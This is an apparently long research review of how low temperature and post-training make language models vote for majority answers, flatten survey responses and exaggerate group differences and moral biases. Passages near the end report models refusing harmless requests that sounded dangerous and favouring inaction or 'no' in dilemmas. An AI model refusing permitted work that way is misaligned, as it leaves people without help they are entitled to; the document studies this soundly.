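The chess experiment used a temperature of 0.001, so the exponent is 1,000. Even a split of 50.1 to 49.9 would become about 98 to 2.

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote among the players. Each time a player faced the position, the move they chose counts as one vote, and the move with the most votes wins. It can win with less than half the votes, as the 40/30/30 split shows. It also needn't be any player's most frequent move, which in the example is a blunder for each player.

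In longer texts, the vote happens one token at a time. Suppose that 40% of authors answer a question with the same sentence beginning "No", while 60% begin with "Yes" and then give one of six different reasons, each equally common. Temperature 0 would select "Yes" and then one of the six reasons, producing an answer that only 10% of authors gave. A vote on complete answers would select the "No" sentence. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that the two procedures generally differ. In a small example from *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), answers starting with a particular uncertain token get a total probability of 0.308 at temperature 0.5, but only 0.213 if the same sharpening applies to complete answers. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) points out that an exact vote on complete answers isn't feasible, because it would have to sum over every possible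 text. Lowering a chatbot's temperature gives the token-by-token vote, so the result can depend on how people happen to begin their sentences.

### Where the improvement came from

Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate how much each move changed the chance of winning. For the network trained on players rated up to 1000, reducing the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its average chance of winning by about two percentage points, and by over five points in some positions. The network still chose Stockfish's top move only 30% of the time, up from 23%. This fits the idea that weak players mostly play sensibly but make occasional serious mistakes. If different players blunder in different ways, choosing the most probable move removes the blunders.

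The researchers suggest that the third network failed to surpass the players it was trained on because those players were too alike. In common positions, moves varied most among players rated up to 1000, less among those rated up to 1300, and least among those rated up to 1500. The researchers argue that a 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes such errors. If so, the mistakes that remain at the 1500 level would be ones that most players make.

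This is a hypothesis, and the measurement covers only positions that occurred many times, mainly openings and endgames. Alternatively, a small network playing without a board may be unable to get much beyond a rating of 1500, whoever it learns from. The near-identical ratings of the two successful networks fit that explanation too.

A low-temperature crowd model also differs from any individual player. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) compared versions of Maia trained on whole rating bands with versions tuned to individuals. For players with 40,000 recorded games, the best-matching crowd version predicted 54.4% of a player's moves, while a version tuned to that player predicted 59.3%. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), crowd versions trained on different rating bands agreed with one another on 65–79% of moves. So players of different skill levels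 have much in common, but they also have personal habits that a vote would remove. The low-temperature model is therefore a sort of typical player, without the mistakes that make each actual player weak.

### Denoising, selection and generalisation

Abreu and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can surpass its sources, one of which is voting. They tested all three using facts about fictional people and places. They gave simulated authors partly correct knowledge of these facts, had them write paragraphs, and trained language models on those paragraphs.

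The mechanism in the chess experiment has been called skill denoising. In a test of it with factual questions, each of 100 authors knew about 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest. The trained model answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. On a typical question, about 20 authors gave the right answer and the other 80 scattered theirs over many wrong ones, so the right answer was easily the most common. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to 20%, as the proof led us to expect.

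Skill selection relies on people writing about what they know. A cryptographer might answer 90% of cryptography questions and 10% of law questions correctly, while a lawyer might have the opposite record. On a test with equal numbers of questions from each field, both score 50%. If they write equal amounts on both subjects, the mixture at temperature 1 also scores 50%. If each writes 90% of the text on their own subject, the mixture scores (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1), or 82%.

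The mixture in this example beats both authors without any change of temperature. That does not contradict the proof, which assumes that every author is equally likely to respond to every input. Here the weights vary with the context, as they do in the Bayesian formula for a mixture. Abreu and colleagues show that for a model to beat two authors, a and b, in this way, it must be true that

average of (rₐ − r_b) × (gₐ − g_b) > 0

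Here rₐ and r_b are the two authors' rewards on a question, gₐ and g_b are the probabilities that each is the one who wrote about it, and the average is over the test questions. On the whole, the better author on a subject has to be the one who writes more about it. Each author in the experiment knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but the model's accuracy was nearly perfect when there were enough authors and they mostly wrote about subjects they knew.

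Skill generalisation means answering a question that no author could answer alone. One author might know who founded a certain town, and another might know where that founder was born, but neither knows where the town's founder was born. A model trained on such authors correctly answered 34% of questions that combined two authors' knowledge, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. The gain was modest, given that the model knew nearly all of the individual facts. When the researchers let the model write out the intermediate step, accuracy rose to over 60%. Writing out the step splits the problem into two questions, each of which some author could answer, so the model needs only selection.

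### When the authors share an error

Voting works well only if people's errors are largely independent and people are right more often than wrong. If 101 people each have a 55% chance of being right, independently of one another, their majority is right about 84% of the time. If they all copied the same source, the majority would be right only 55% of the time. If each has a 45% chance, with independent errors, the majority is right only about 16% of the time.

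In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) compared the effects of random and shared errors by training small networks on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A network that only matched these frequencies would give the correct solution half the probability and divide the other half among the possible errors. When the errors were random, a network with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the probability. Smaller networks trained on the same text showed no such preference.

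When every error of a given kind followed a single false rule, the networks no longer preferred the correct solution. The 86-million-parameter network chose it in 49% of comparisons. When the false rule accounted for 60% of the solutions, the networks preferred the false answer in 72% of comparisons, and when it accounted for 80%, they preferred it in 90%. These results come from one researcher's preprint, and he has withdrawn several claims from an earlier version. He also found one false rule, of a different design, over which the networks somewhat preferred the correct answer. The overall pattern still fits the mixture argument, because next-token training rewards a network for reproducing a popular error.

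TruthfulQA, a test built from questions whose most common internet answer is wrong, showed the same problem in early language models. As Andreas recounts, larger models were wrong more often than smaller ones, presumably because they were better at reproducing common answers. That trend no longer holds, and Joshi and colleagues cite follow-up work in which still larger models became more truthful again. Lowering the temperature can't fix an error that is the most common answer, but changing the context can if the prompt gives more weight to a minority of authors who know better.

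### From moves and facts to values

Each of these experiments measured success independently of the authors' opinions. Bad chess moves lost games against Stockfish, and the researchers had a list of the true facts or could check the algebra. Values have no comparable test that everyone accepts. Suppose that 70% of a training set comes from people who believe that women shouldn't vote, as might be true of some nineteenth-century collections. At temperature 0.1, an exact mixture would endorse that belief in more than 99.9% of its answers. Lowering the temperature improved the chess players, but it amplifies the majority's view whether that view is right or wrong. This is one simple way overshoot can occur, though released models can exaggerate human tendencies for other reasons.

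If a society's values are whatever most of its members believe, the vote can't be wrong about them. In that case, the model hasn't surpassed any of the people it learned from and has only become more uniform than they are.

Voting could still improve conduct where people fall short of a standard they share. Zhang and colleagues prove that low temperature helps even when all the data come from a single expert who usually makes the best move but sometimes makes a random one. If nearly everyone thinks it wrong to insult strangers but does it on the occasional bad day, a low-temperature model of their writing should be politer than any of them. This works only if the lapses are scattered. If 55% of people return an insult when someone insults them first, a model at temperature 0 will return it every time, which would make it worse in that situation than most individuals who sometimes hold back.

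The vote also removes rare conduct that is admirable. If one person in twenty would report an employer's fraud despite serious personal consequences, a temperature-0 model of that population never would. The vote removes a brilliant chess move that few players find, just as it removes a blunder. Zhang and colleagues similarly say that their results offer no evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

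Selection would carry over to values if people with better judgment about a moral question wrote more about it. Lawyers write more about law because it is their job, but it is much less clear that the people who write most about revenge, immigration or raising children are the wisest on those subjects. They may be the angriest or most certain. None of these experiments tested this.

The voting account doesn't extend straightforwardly to chatbots either. Post-training can also make a model's answers nearly unanimous, but the model's most common answer need not be the one that was most common among the original authors, as was the case with the models that chose between thirty numbers.

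## Surveys: does a model answer like one person, an average or a population?

Pollsters and psychologists have published questionnaire answers from large numbers of people. A researcher can give a language model the same questionnaire many times and compare the average and spread of its answers with the average and spread of people's answers.

Some researchers ask the model for its own answer. Others describe a respondent, such as a married, 62-year-old churchgoer who votes Republican, and ask how that person would answer. Both groups either sample answers one at a time or read the probabilities the model assigns to the options "A", "B" and so on. Reading the probabilities takes a single step and gives the proportions that repeated sampling at temperature 1 would approach.

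### Where the spread comes from

Answers to a poll vary because the respondents differ, but model answers can vary for several reasons, which studies of "synthetic respondents" don't always distinguish.

| What changes between answers | What stays the same | What a human-like spread would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Only the random draw | Model and prompt | The model behaves like a crowd without any help |
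| The described respondent | Model and question | The model varies its answers with the description about as much as people vary |
| The model | Prompt | Models differ from one another about as much as people do |

The spread across described respondents also has two parts, which add up. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and

total variance = variance between group averages + average variance within groups

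Suppose half a country lives in cities and half in villages. On the 7-point trust item, city dwellers average 4 and villagers 6, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in each group. The total variance is 1 + 2.25 = 3.25, so the standard deviation is 1.8. A model that answers 4 for every city dweller and 6 for every villager gets both averages right, but its standard deviation is only 1.0. If it answers 3 and 7 instead, the standard deviation is 2.0, slightly more than people's. Judged by total spread alone, this model would resemble the real population, even though it doubles the gap between the groups and removes all variation within them.

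### The early surveys

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) popularized the idea of polling a model instead of people. They used GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020. For each participant in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, they wrote a short first-person backstory and had GPT-3 complete a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for". They called the result a silicon sample.

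The method corrects a defect of the mixture described earlier, which gives authors weight according to how much they wrote. Argyle and colleagues took the weights from the survey instead:

P(vote) = Σ_b P(vote | b) · P(b)

Here b is a backstory and P(b) is its share of the survey sample. The model supplies only P(vote | b), the probability of a vote given the backstory.

For 2012, GPT-3 gave the Republican candidate 39.1% of the vote, against 40.4% among the human participants. The figures were 43.2% and 47.7% for 2016, and 47.2% and 41.2% for 2020. GPT-3 can't have memorised the 2020 result, because its training text ended in 2019. Silicon voters agreed with their matching humans 85–89% of the time, depending on the year. However, the backstories included the person's party and ideology, so the model often only had to predict that people would vote for their own party's candidate. Agreement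 was 97% for strong partisans but 53–62% for independents, which is little better than chance. Argyle and colleagues did not claim that their method could simulate a particular individual.

They also tested whether GPT-3 could reproduce the associations between people's answers. They gave it a participant's answers to eleven questions and had it supply the twelfth. The resulting associations were close to those in the human data, with an average difference of 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1, although overestimates and underestimates could partly cancel in that average. This is some evidence that the model's answers are consistent within a context, as a crowd model's should be.

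*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers with those of 60 US demographic groups on topics from abortion to automation. The answers differed substantially, even when the prompt steered the model towards a particular group. Some models tuned with human feedback leaned left. The groups whose opinions the models reflected worst included people over 65 and widowed people.

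In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey to 43 models and recorded the probability each model gave to each lettered option. All the models had a substantial bias towards whichever answer was labelled "A". Reversing the order of "male" and "female" could change the population implied by GPT-2's answers from mostly male to mostly female. When the researchers averaged over every possible order, the base models' answers were close to evenly split on nearly every question, including those on which almost all Americans give the same answer.

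That result undermines comparisons with demographic groups. Suppose a model splits 50/50 on every question, while one group splits 55/45 on some question and another splits 90/10. The model will seem to represent the first group's opinions, even though its answers don't depend on the question. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that this could explain much of the apparent resemblance between models and particular groups. In this report's terms, many of those models answered like no one. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and many were tiny by present standards. Post-training did tend to bring the answers of models with more than 70 billion parameters closer to the census figures.

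Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, repeated the silicon-sample approach with ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, a post-trained model. They gave it descriptions of 7,530 real participants in the election survey and, about 30 times for each, had it rate 16 groups and parties from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The average ratings were close to the human ones, but the ratings varied less. They then estimated how ratings change with each personal characteristic when the others stay fixed. In 48% of cases, the estimate from the synthetic data differed significantly from the human one, and in about a third of those cases it had the opposite sign, which comparing averages alone would not have revealed.

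In their main analysis, Bisbee and colleagues averaged the 30 draws for each description, which removes most of the variation between draws. They used a single draw to calculate uncertainty. Many silicon-sample studies draw only one answer per description, so their data can't show how much the answers to the same description vary. The same prompt also gave different results in July 2023 than in April, after OpenAI had updated the model.

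The two studies used different questions and prompts, so post-training may not explain why ChatGPT's answers showed less of a population's variety than GPT-3's. Matched pairs of models provide better evidence.

### Population benchmarks

*SimBench* supplies many such pairs. It combines 20 sets of human data, including opinion polls, personality inventories, moral dilemmas and choices between gambles, and tests how closely 45 models can match the distribution of people's answers. The distance D between two distributions is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one into the other. A model's score on a question is

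S = 100 × (1 − D(people, model) / D(people, even split))

A perfect match scores 100, and splitting the answers evenly among the options scores 0. (In practice the denominator is an average over the whole dataset, since the formula breaks down when people themselves split evenly.)

The formula shows why flattening does little harm on some questions and a lot on others. Suppose a model always gives the majority's answer to a yes–no question. It scores 89 if 95% of people say yes, 0 (no better than an even split) if 75% do, and −300 if 60% do. So a model that behaves like a typical person is a good stand-in for the public only when nearly everyone agrees.

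Across 13 matched pairs, post-training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. As disagreement grew, the benefit shrank, disappearing at a level equivalent to a split of about 76 to 24 on a yes–no question. On more divided questions, post-training made the match worse.

The highest overall score was 40.8, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Ten models scored below zero. Larger models did better, so current ones may well have improved. Giving models more time to reason made almost no difference. Scores fell when the prompt named a demographic group, most of all when the group was defined by religious practice. On questionnaires about manipulativeness and belief in conspiracies, even the best models often did worse than an even split across the answer options, possibly because post-training discourages such answers.

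However, the researchers tested the two versions of each model differently. For base models, they read off the probabilities of the options. They asked post-trained models to state percentages, because this gave better results. Grief-Albert and colleagues call this second task estimation, and a model can do it well without behaving like a crowd. Among eight models, the scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a demanding test of knowledge and reasoning, as one would expect if the test of survey answers largely measures how much a model knows about people. The best base model scored only 15.9, so the base models did not reproduce a crowd's answers accurately either.

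Tests on current opinion have been discouraging. Past elections are easy for later models to reproduce, since the results are in their training text. In one study described by Verasight (2025), a chatbot's answers about the 2020 US election correlated above 0.9 with the real results by state. When Verasight and the pollster G. Elliott Morris compared models with a new poll, the models were off by 4 to 23 percentage points on approval of Donald Trump and voting intention, according to FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025). The average error for the main demographic subgroups was about 8 points. Around 3% of people said they didn't know, which the best model almost never did. Verasight sells surveys of human respondents, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but academic work has found similar weaknesses. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in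 *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, tested 18 models against a large US election survey and reported that they did poorly on subgroups and were severely sensitive to prompt wording. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tried two ways of generating samples with GPT-5.4, and both diverged meaningfully from the human samples.

It is hard to say how much of this comes from the model, because the researcher's choices also affect the results. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) generated silicon samples in 252 ways, varying the model, the sampling settings and the detail of the descriptions, among other things. Different but defensible choices led to different conclusions about how faithful the samples were.

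One such choice is whether to ask for a number. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes having the model answer in its own words, then converting the answer to a rating by measuring its similarity to reference statements. On 57 surveys about personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses, this method reproduced people's ranking of the products about 90% as reliably as repeating the survey with people would, and the spread of ratings was realistic. Some flattening may therefore arise when a model converts an opinion into a number, though buying intentions for toiletries are a fairly easy test.

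Another approach adds the missing variety from outside the language model. *CrowdLLM* (Lin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model only to produce a reference answer. A second, much smaller model, trained on human data, then shifts that answer for each imagined participant, which supplies much of the variety. Lin and colleagues report a better match to human data in voting, product ratings and other tasks.

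### Eight models and 5,171 people

Most of these studies ask a model to imitate somebody. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, instead asked eight post-trained models for their own answers, without describing a respondent. They used an 18-item inventory of basic beliefs about the world, which psychologists had already given to 5,171 adults. Its four scales run from 0 to 5. "Safe" measures the belief that the world is safe and cooperative, "Enticing" that it is worth exploring, and "Alive" that it is animate and has intentions. "Good" is an overall scale that uses most of the same items.

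The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each took the inventory ten times at temperature 0.7, or at its default setting if the developer did not allow a choice. The researchers also tested the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B.

| Scale | People: mean (standard deviation) | Average of the eight models | Base Llama | Post-trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
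| Good | 3.35 (0.73) | Below the human mean | Within the human range | Below the range |
| Safe | 2.88 (0.91) | Below | Within | Below |
| Enticing | 3.83 (0.77) | Below, smallest gap | Just below | Not significantly different from base |
| Alive | 3.01 (1.15) | Below, largest gap | Within | Below |

The human range is one standard deviation on either side of the mean. If scores follow a bell curve, about one person in six scores below that range. So a real person might give the post-trained Llama's answers on three scales, but that person would be gloomier than most. Claude Opus 5, by contrast, was close to the human mean on every scale except "Alive".

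Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that a model trained to anticipate harm in all sorts of requests may come to represent the world as less safe and less good. They acknowledge that one pair of models can't establish this. They also cite Kim and colleagues, who removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests from smaller models and found that the models' answers on belief surveys moved closer to those people give. That makes safety training a plausible cause. The comparison with people is weakened by the human sample, which was self-selected and mostly American, and by the format of the prompts. The base Llama received each item as a line in a transcript between a user and an assistant, so it may already have been writing as some sort of chatbot.

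The spread of scores is harder to interpret than the averages. Scores varied least when one model retook the inventory, more between models, and most between people. The narrow spread between models indicates that they are alike, but this doesn't establish flattening, because models can be alike whether they resemble crowds or single people. If all eight models were perfect crowds drawn from the same public, their averages would be almost identical, because each would be an estimate of the same population mean.

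The variation within each model is small partly because of the method. The researchers put every item in a new conversation, so a model that perfectly imitated a crowd would answer each one as a different person. In the earlier example of believers and sceptics, people's totals out of ten paranormal claims have a standard deviation of 4.1, because most people endorse nearly all the claims or hardly any. If an exact mixture of these people answers each claim in a new conversation, each total combines answers from believers and sceptics. The standard deviation then falls to 1.6, even though the answers to each claim are as divided as before.

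Comparing the two Llamas avoids this problem, since both answered one item at a time at the same temperature. The base version varied more from one administration of the inventory to the next, so the researchers gave it twenty administrations instead of ten. This fits the other evidence that post-training narrows a model's answers. Putting the whole inventory in one conversation would better test whether the base version behaves like a crowd.

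The researchers also gave the eight models a questionnaire with 42 questions about human nature, knowledge, morality and similar subjects. It has 119 possible positions, and all eight models gave the same verdict every time on 53 of them. Averaged across questions, the same model chose different options 13% of the time when asked twice, and two different models differed 22% of the time. No human norms exist for this questionnaire, so it is unclear whether people would differ more.

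Lopez-Sola and colleagues then repeated both surveys after a one-sentence prompt telling the model it was an AI agent, a philosopher, a tax accountant, or a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes. In the survey of basic beliefs, "AI agent" and "philosopher" had no effect on any scale, and the two tax identities had small effects. The accountant who helps with evasion rated the world as less good and less safe, but more alive. (Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to play this part.) Answers to the longer questionnaire changed more. The philosopher leaned towards the view that reality is spiritual, and the ordinary accountant towards hierarchical authority. The accountant who helps with evasion changed the most positions, especially moral and social ones.

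The researchers conclude that the basic beliefs behave more like stable dispositions. If so, the Assistant keeps its view of the world when it is given a different job, much as a person would. But one sentence may simply be too little context to bring in a different character. A 171-word prompt about mindfulness and care raised the "Safe" and "Alive" scores, and a 60-message conversation between two copies of a model raised all four scales. These results favour the second reading, although the texts also differed from the identity sentences in content. Scores from real philosophers and tax accountants would help, because if their beliefs hardly differ, a model that barely changes its answers is imitating them correctly.

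### Predicting one particular person

A model might match a population and still fail to answer as any given member of it would. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) with 125 Facebook users who had taken a personality test. They gave each user's posts to a model and had it complete a 60-item inventory as that person. The inventory scores five traits from 1 to 5. They tested GPT-4 and three small open models, all at temperature 0.

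The models often did better than a baseline that drew a random score from a large reference population, but this baseline is easy to beat. If scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, always guessing the average gives a typical error of 0.80σ, while a random draw gives 1.13σ because the guess varies as well as the person's score. Guessing the average therefore reduces the error by 29% without using any information about the individual. The table compares this reduction with some of the errors that Di Cursi and colleagues report, assuming that the Facebook users resembled the reference population.

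| Trait and model | Random draw | The same, less 29% | Model with the person's posts | Model without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness, Gemma | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Neuroticism, Gemma | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Agreeableness, GPT-4 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

Gemma did slightly better when given no information about the person. GPT-4 did use the posts to judge agreeableness, but guessing the same score for everyone might have been more accurate. The posts helped more clearly in other tests. With the whole inventory in one prompt, they cut Llama's error on agreeableness from 1.33 to 0.68, mainly because its answers without them were so far off.

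The low average error also hid large errors for people with unusual scores. When GPT-4 was given the posts, its error on openness was 0.50 overall, but about 1.1 for the least open quarter of users, 0.4 for the middle half and 0.2 for the most open quarter. The median user scored 4.25 out of 5 on openness, so a model that rates everyone as open-minded will be right about most of them. Giving the models more of a person's writing did not reliably help.

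In another version of the test, the researchers gave the models the person's actual trait scores instead of posts. GPT-4 could then complete the inventory fairly accurately for people with low, middling and high extraversion or neuroticism. The small models still tended to drift towards typical answers at one end of the scale or the other, so they had trouble answering as an unusual person even when they didn't have to infer personality from Facebook posts. All four models are old or small, and Di Cursi and colleagues expect that newer ones may do better.

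### From answers to conduct

Psychologists put some trust in people's questionnaire answers because they have compared them with how the same people behave. The same link may not hold for a language model, which could have learned what people say on questionnaires separately from what they do. In *SimBench*, models matched people's stated opinions better than their choices in gambles and moral dilemmas, and even those choices were hypothetical. Some of the researchers who introduced silicon samples now stress this problem. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) uses the validation of model output as its main example of what sound inference about people requires.

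A model's survey answers may reveal little about how it handles other requests. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave models both surveys and requests for dangerous scientific information. The models that had often complied before became much more likely to refuse when they played the tax evader, even though playing a criminal who thinks poorly of the world might be expected to make them more willing to help. They also refused many more harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous.

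## Where models exaggerate human opinions and biases

Post-training tends to make a model's answers less varied, but they don't always settle near the human average, as a moderate person's would. An assistant can have a stronger bias than the people who took the same test. When it writes as members of different social groups, it can also exaggerate the differences between those groups.

### Moral dilemmas

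Much of the evidence concerns omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to several assistants. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) lists the assistants as GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the post-trained Llama 3.1. Thirteen dilemmas were moral, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine, such as whether to save water in a drought, set self-interest against the common good.

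On the moral dilemmas, the assistants usually endorsed inaction, and did so more often than people, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule. On the other nine, they were more altruistic than people. Figures in 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* suggest that these two results are connected. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it required action or not. The assistants did the same when it required action, but chose it 99.25% of the time when it required none. Averaged over the two cases, they chose altruism and inaction about 75% of the time each, so the two preferences were similar in size and cancelled out when altruism required action.

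In two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, Cheung and colleagues varied the wording of the questions. Suppose you are on an important call and your roommate needs help. A model that favours inaction would answer no to "Do you leave the call?" and yes to "Do you stay on the call?" A model that favours the word "no" would answer no to both, which is contradictory advice. The assistants had both biases. On dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, 404 Media reports an average yes–no gap of 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four assistants. People barely have the bias towards "no", so it is better described as a new bias than as an exaggerated human one.

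In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on a larger set of 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one version of an example dilemma, a friend will put down an injured deer only if you tell him to. In the other, he will do it unless you stop him. A model that answers no both times leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it die in the second, so its answers can't reflect a view about the deer. The smaller models in each family answered no to both versions more often.

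| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12 and 27 billion parameters) | 55% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) | 49% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5 (9 and 27 billion) | 27% | 17% |

These rates probably overstate how common the problem is, because Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas on which a model gave conflicting answers when playing five kinds of moral philosopher. The average rate was about 30% on the selected dilemmas and 17% on a random sample of the full set. Inaction always corresponds to "no", so the test can't distinguish omission bias from a preference for the word "no". It also compares models only with one another, so it doesn't show whether the larger models still exceed the human level. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, 6%, but it recommended action in both versions 23% of the time, which is equally inconsistent.

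Formatting can also make a model's opinion look extreme. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) gave four models dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. The models' preferences, such as saving humans over pets, broadly matched people's but seemed more uncompromising. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) then showed that answers to such dilemmas are highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)", and concluded that the earlier findings do not stand. Cheung and colleagues varied the wording and measured its effect, so their results are more secure.

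Models can exaggerate human biases in medicine as well as in ethics. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, reports that models making clinical recommendations had many of the same biases as practising doctors, often to a greater degree.

### Caricatures of social groups

Exaggeration is easy to see when a model writes as a member of a group. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) had GPT-4 respond to the topic of computers and electronics. It discussed the topic when writing as "a person", but mostly discussed issues of identity when writing as a nonbinary person.

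They call this caricature, and define it by two conditions. Individuation means that the group's responses are recognisably different from the default ones, which they tested by training a classifier to tell the two apart. But people in different groups may really have different views, so a difference alone isn't a caricature. The responses must also exaggerate the group's supposed characteristics at the expense of the topic. The researchers measured this as

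exaggeration = (s(group, topic) − s(topic)) / (s(group) − s(topic))

The score s measures how far the model's responses to prompts that mention both a topic and a group lean from language typical of the topic towards language typical of the group. Its responses to prompts that mention only the topic or only the group define what is typical. A score of 0 means naming the group made no difference on this measure, and a score of 1 means the model wrote as if the prompt had named no topic. GPT-4 produced the strongest caricatures for political groups and marginalised racial and ethnic groups, and on general, uncontroversial topics. Because all the responses come from the model, the score can't show how far its portrayal of a group differs from the actual group.

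In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared free-text answers from four 2023 models with answers from members of each group and from outsiders imitating them. The study covered 16 identities and 3,200 participants. When the models were asked what it is like to be a person with impaired vision in America, their answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers than to the members' in 18 of 24 comparisons (four models on six measures of similarity). For White people, this was true in 23 of 24. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote that it could not fully see the images of crowds at the border. A sighted person imitating someone with impaired vision seems more likely to include that detail than someone who has impaired vision.

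The models' answers were also less varied than the group members' on nearly every measure. One nonbinary participant wrote about using both he/him and they/them pronouns, and another about misconceptions over who counts as nonbinary. The models often described only the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored.

### Larger gaps between groups, less variety within them

A model can exaggerate the differences between groups while making the answers within each group too similar, as in the earlier example of city dwellers and villagers. To see how this affects individuals, suppose ten northerners and ten southerners rate their support for a new railway from 1 to 7, and a model then answers as each of them. The numbers are invented.

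| Who answers | Answers | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northerners | 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 7 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Southerners | 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 6 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| Model as northerners | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Model as southerners | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

In the model's answers, the gap between the two groups' averages triples from 1 point to 3, while the spread within each group falls by almost two thirds. If every real northerner is paired with every real southerner, the southerner is more enthusiastic in 22 of the 100 pairs. This never happens with the model's northerners and southerners. Yet the model's overall average is 4.0, the same as people's, and its overall standard deviation is 1.6 compared with their 1.4. The model makes the typical northerner too enthusiastic, but it also loses the most extreme individuals,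 since none of its northerners gives a 7.

Because of both changes, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups rises from 12% among the people (0.25 / (0.25 + 1.85)) to 90% in the model (2.25 / (2.25 + 0.25)). Where someone lives is therefore a much better predictor of their opinion in the model than among real people.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found distortions of this size when they tested two Llama models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on questions from two real surveys, the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but it explained up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. The models overstated the importance of identity for nearly every combination of question and group, and the larger models did so at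 least as much as the smallest.

Chen and colleagues also found that the models widened gaps between groups two- to fourfold, and that someone who used the models' answers to choose which group to target would have chosen wrongly in 50–72% of cases. Exaggeration alone would have kept the groups in the right order, so the models must also have been wrong about which group held which view, or found differences where people had none.

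*Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026) reports a similar error about whom people know. Two Llama models and Qwen2.5 72B gave Democratic voters too much contact with Democrats, and gave Republican voters too little. Again, larger models did not remove the error.

### Possible causes

One possible explanation is sharpening, in which the most common answer becomes more probable, as it does at low temperature. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another agree with a statement. At temperature 0.5, a model that had learned each group's mix of answers exactly would produce "agree" 69% of the time for the first group and 31% for the second. At temperature 0, the figures would be 100% and 0%. The gap between the groups would grow from 20 points to 100, and all disagreement within them would disappear. But if 60% of one group and 80% of the other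 agreed, the model would produce "agree" every time for both at temperature 0, and the gap would vanish. Sharpening therefore exaggerates some differences and hides others, so it alone is unlikely to explain distortions that appear on nearly every question.

Wang and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, and when they raised it to 1.4, GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's. The temperature setting therefore doesn't explain the flattening in their experiments. They attribute the flattening to next-token training, arguing that such training rewards likely outputs. That can't be the whole explanation, since an ideal next-token predictor reproduces the full split of opinion at temperature 1. They also found flattening in a model whose developers had removed moralising responses from its fine-tuning data, but that model had still been fine-tuned,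 so the result doesn't show what a base model would do.

Identity labels may also cause exaggeration by calling up stereotypes. Authors seldom state their own race or disability, so a phrase such as "a Black woman" often appears in text about Black women rather than by them. Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the label with a distinctive name, such as Darnell Pierre for a Black man. The responses for Black men and women usually moved closer to those of real group members but did not match them. Names helped less for White men and women.

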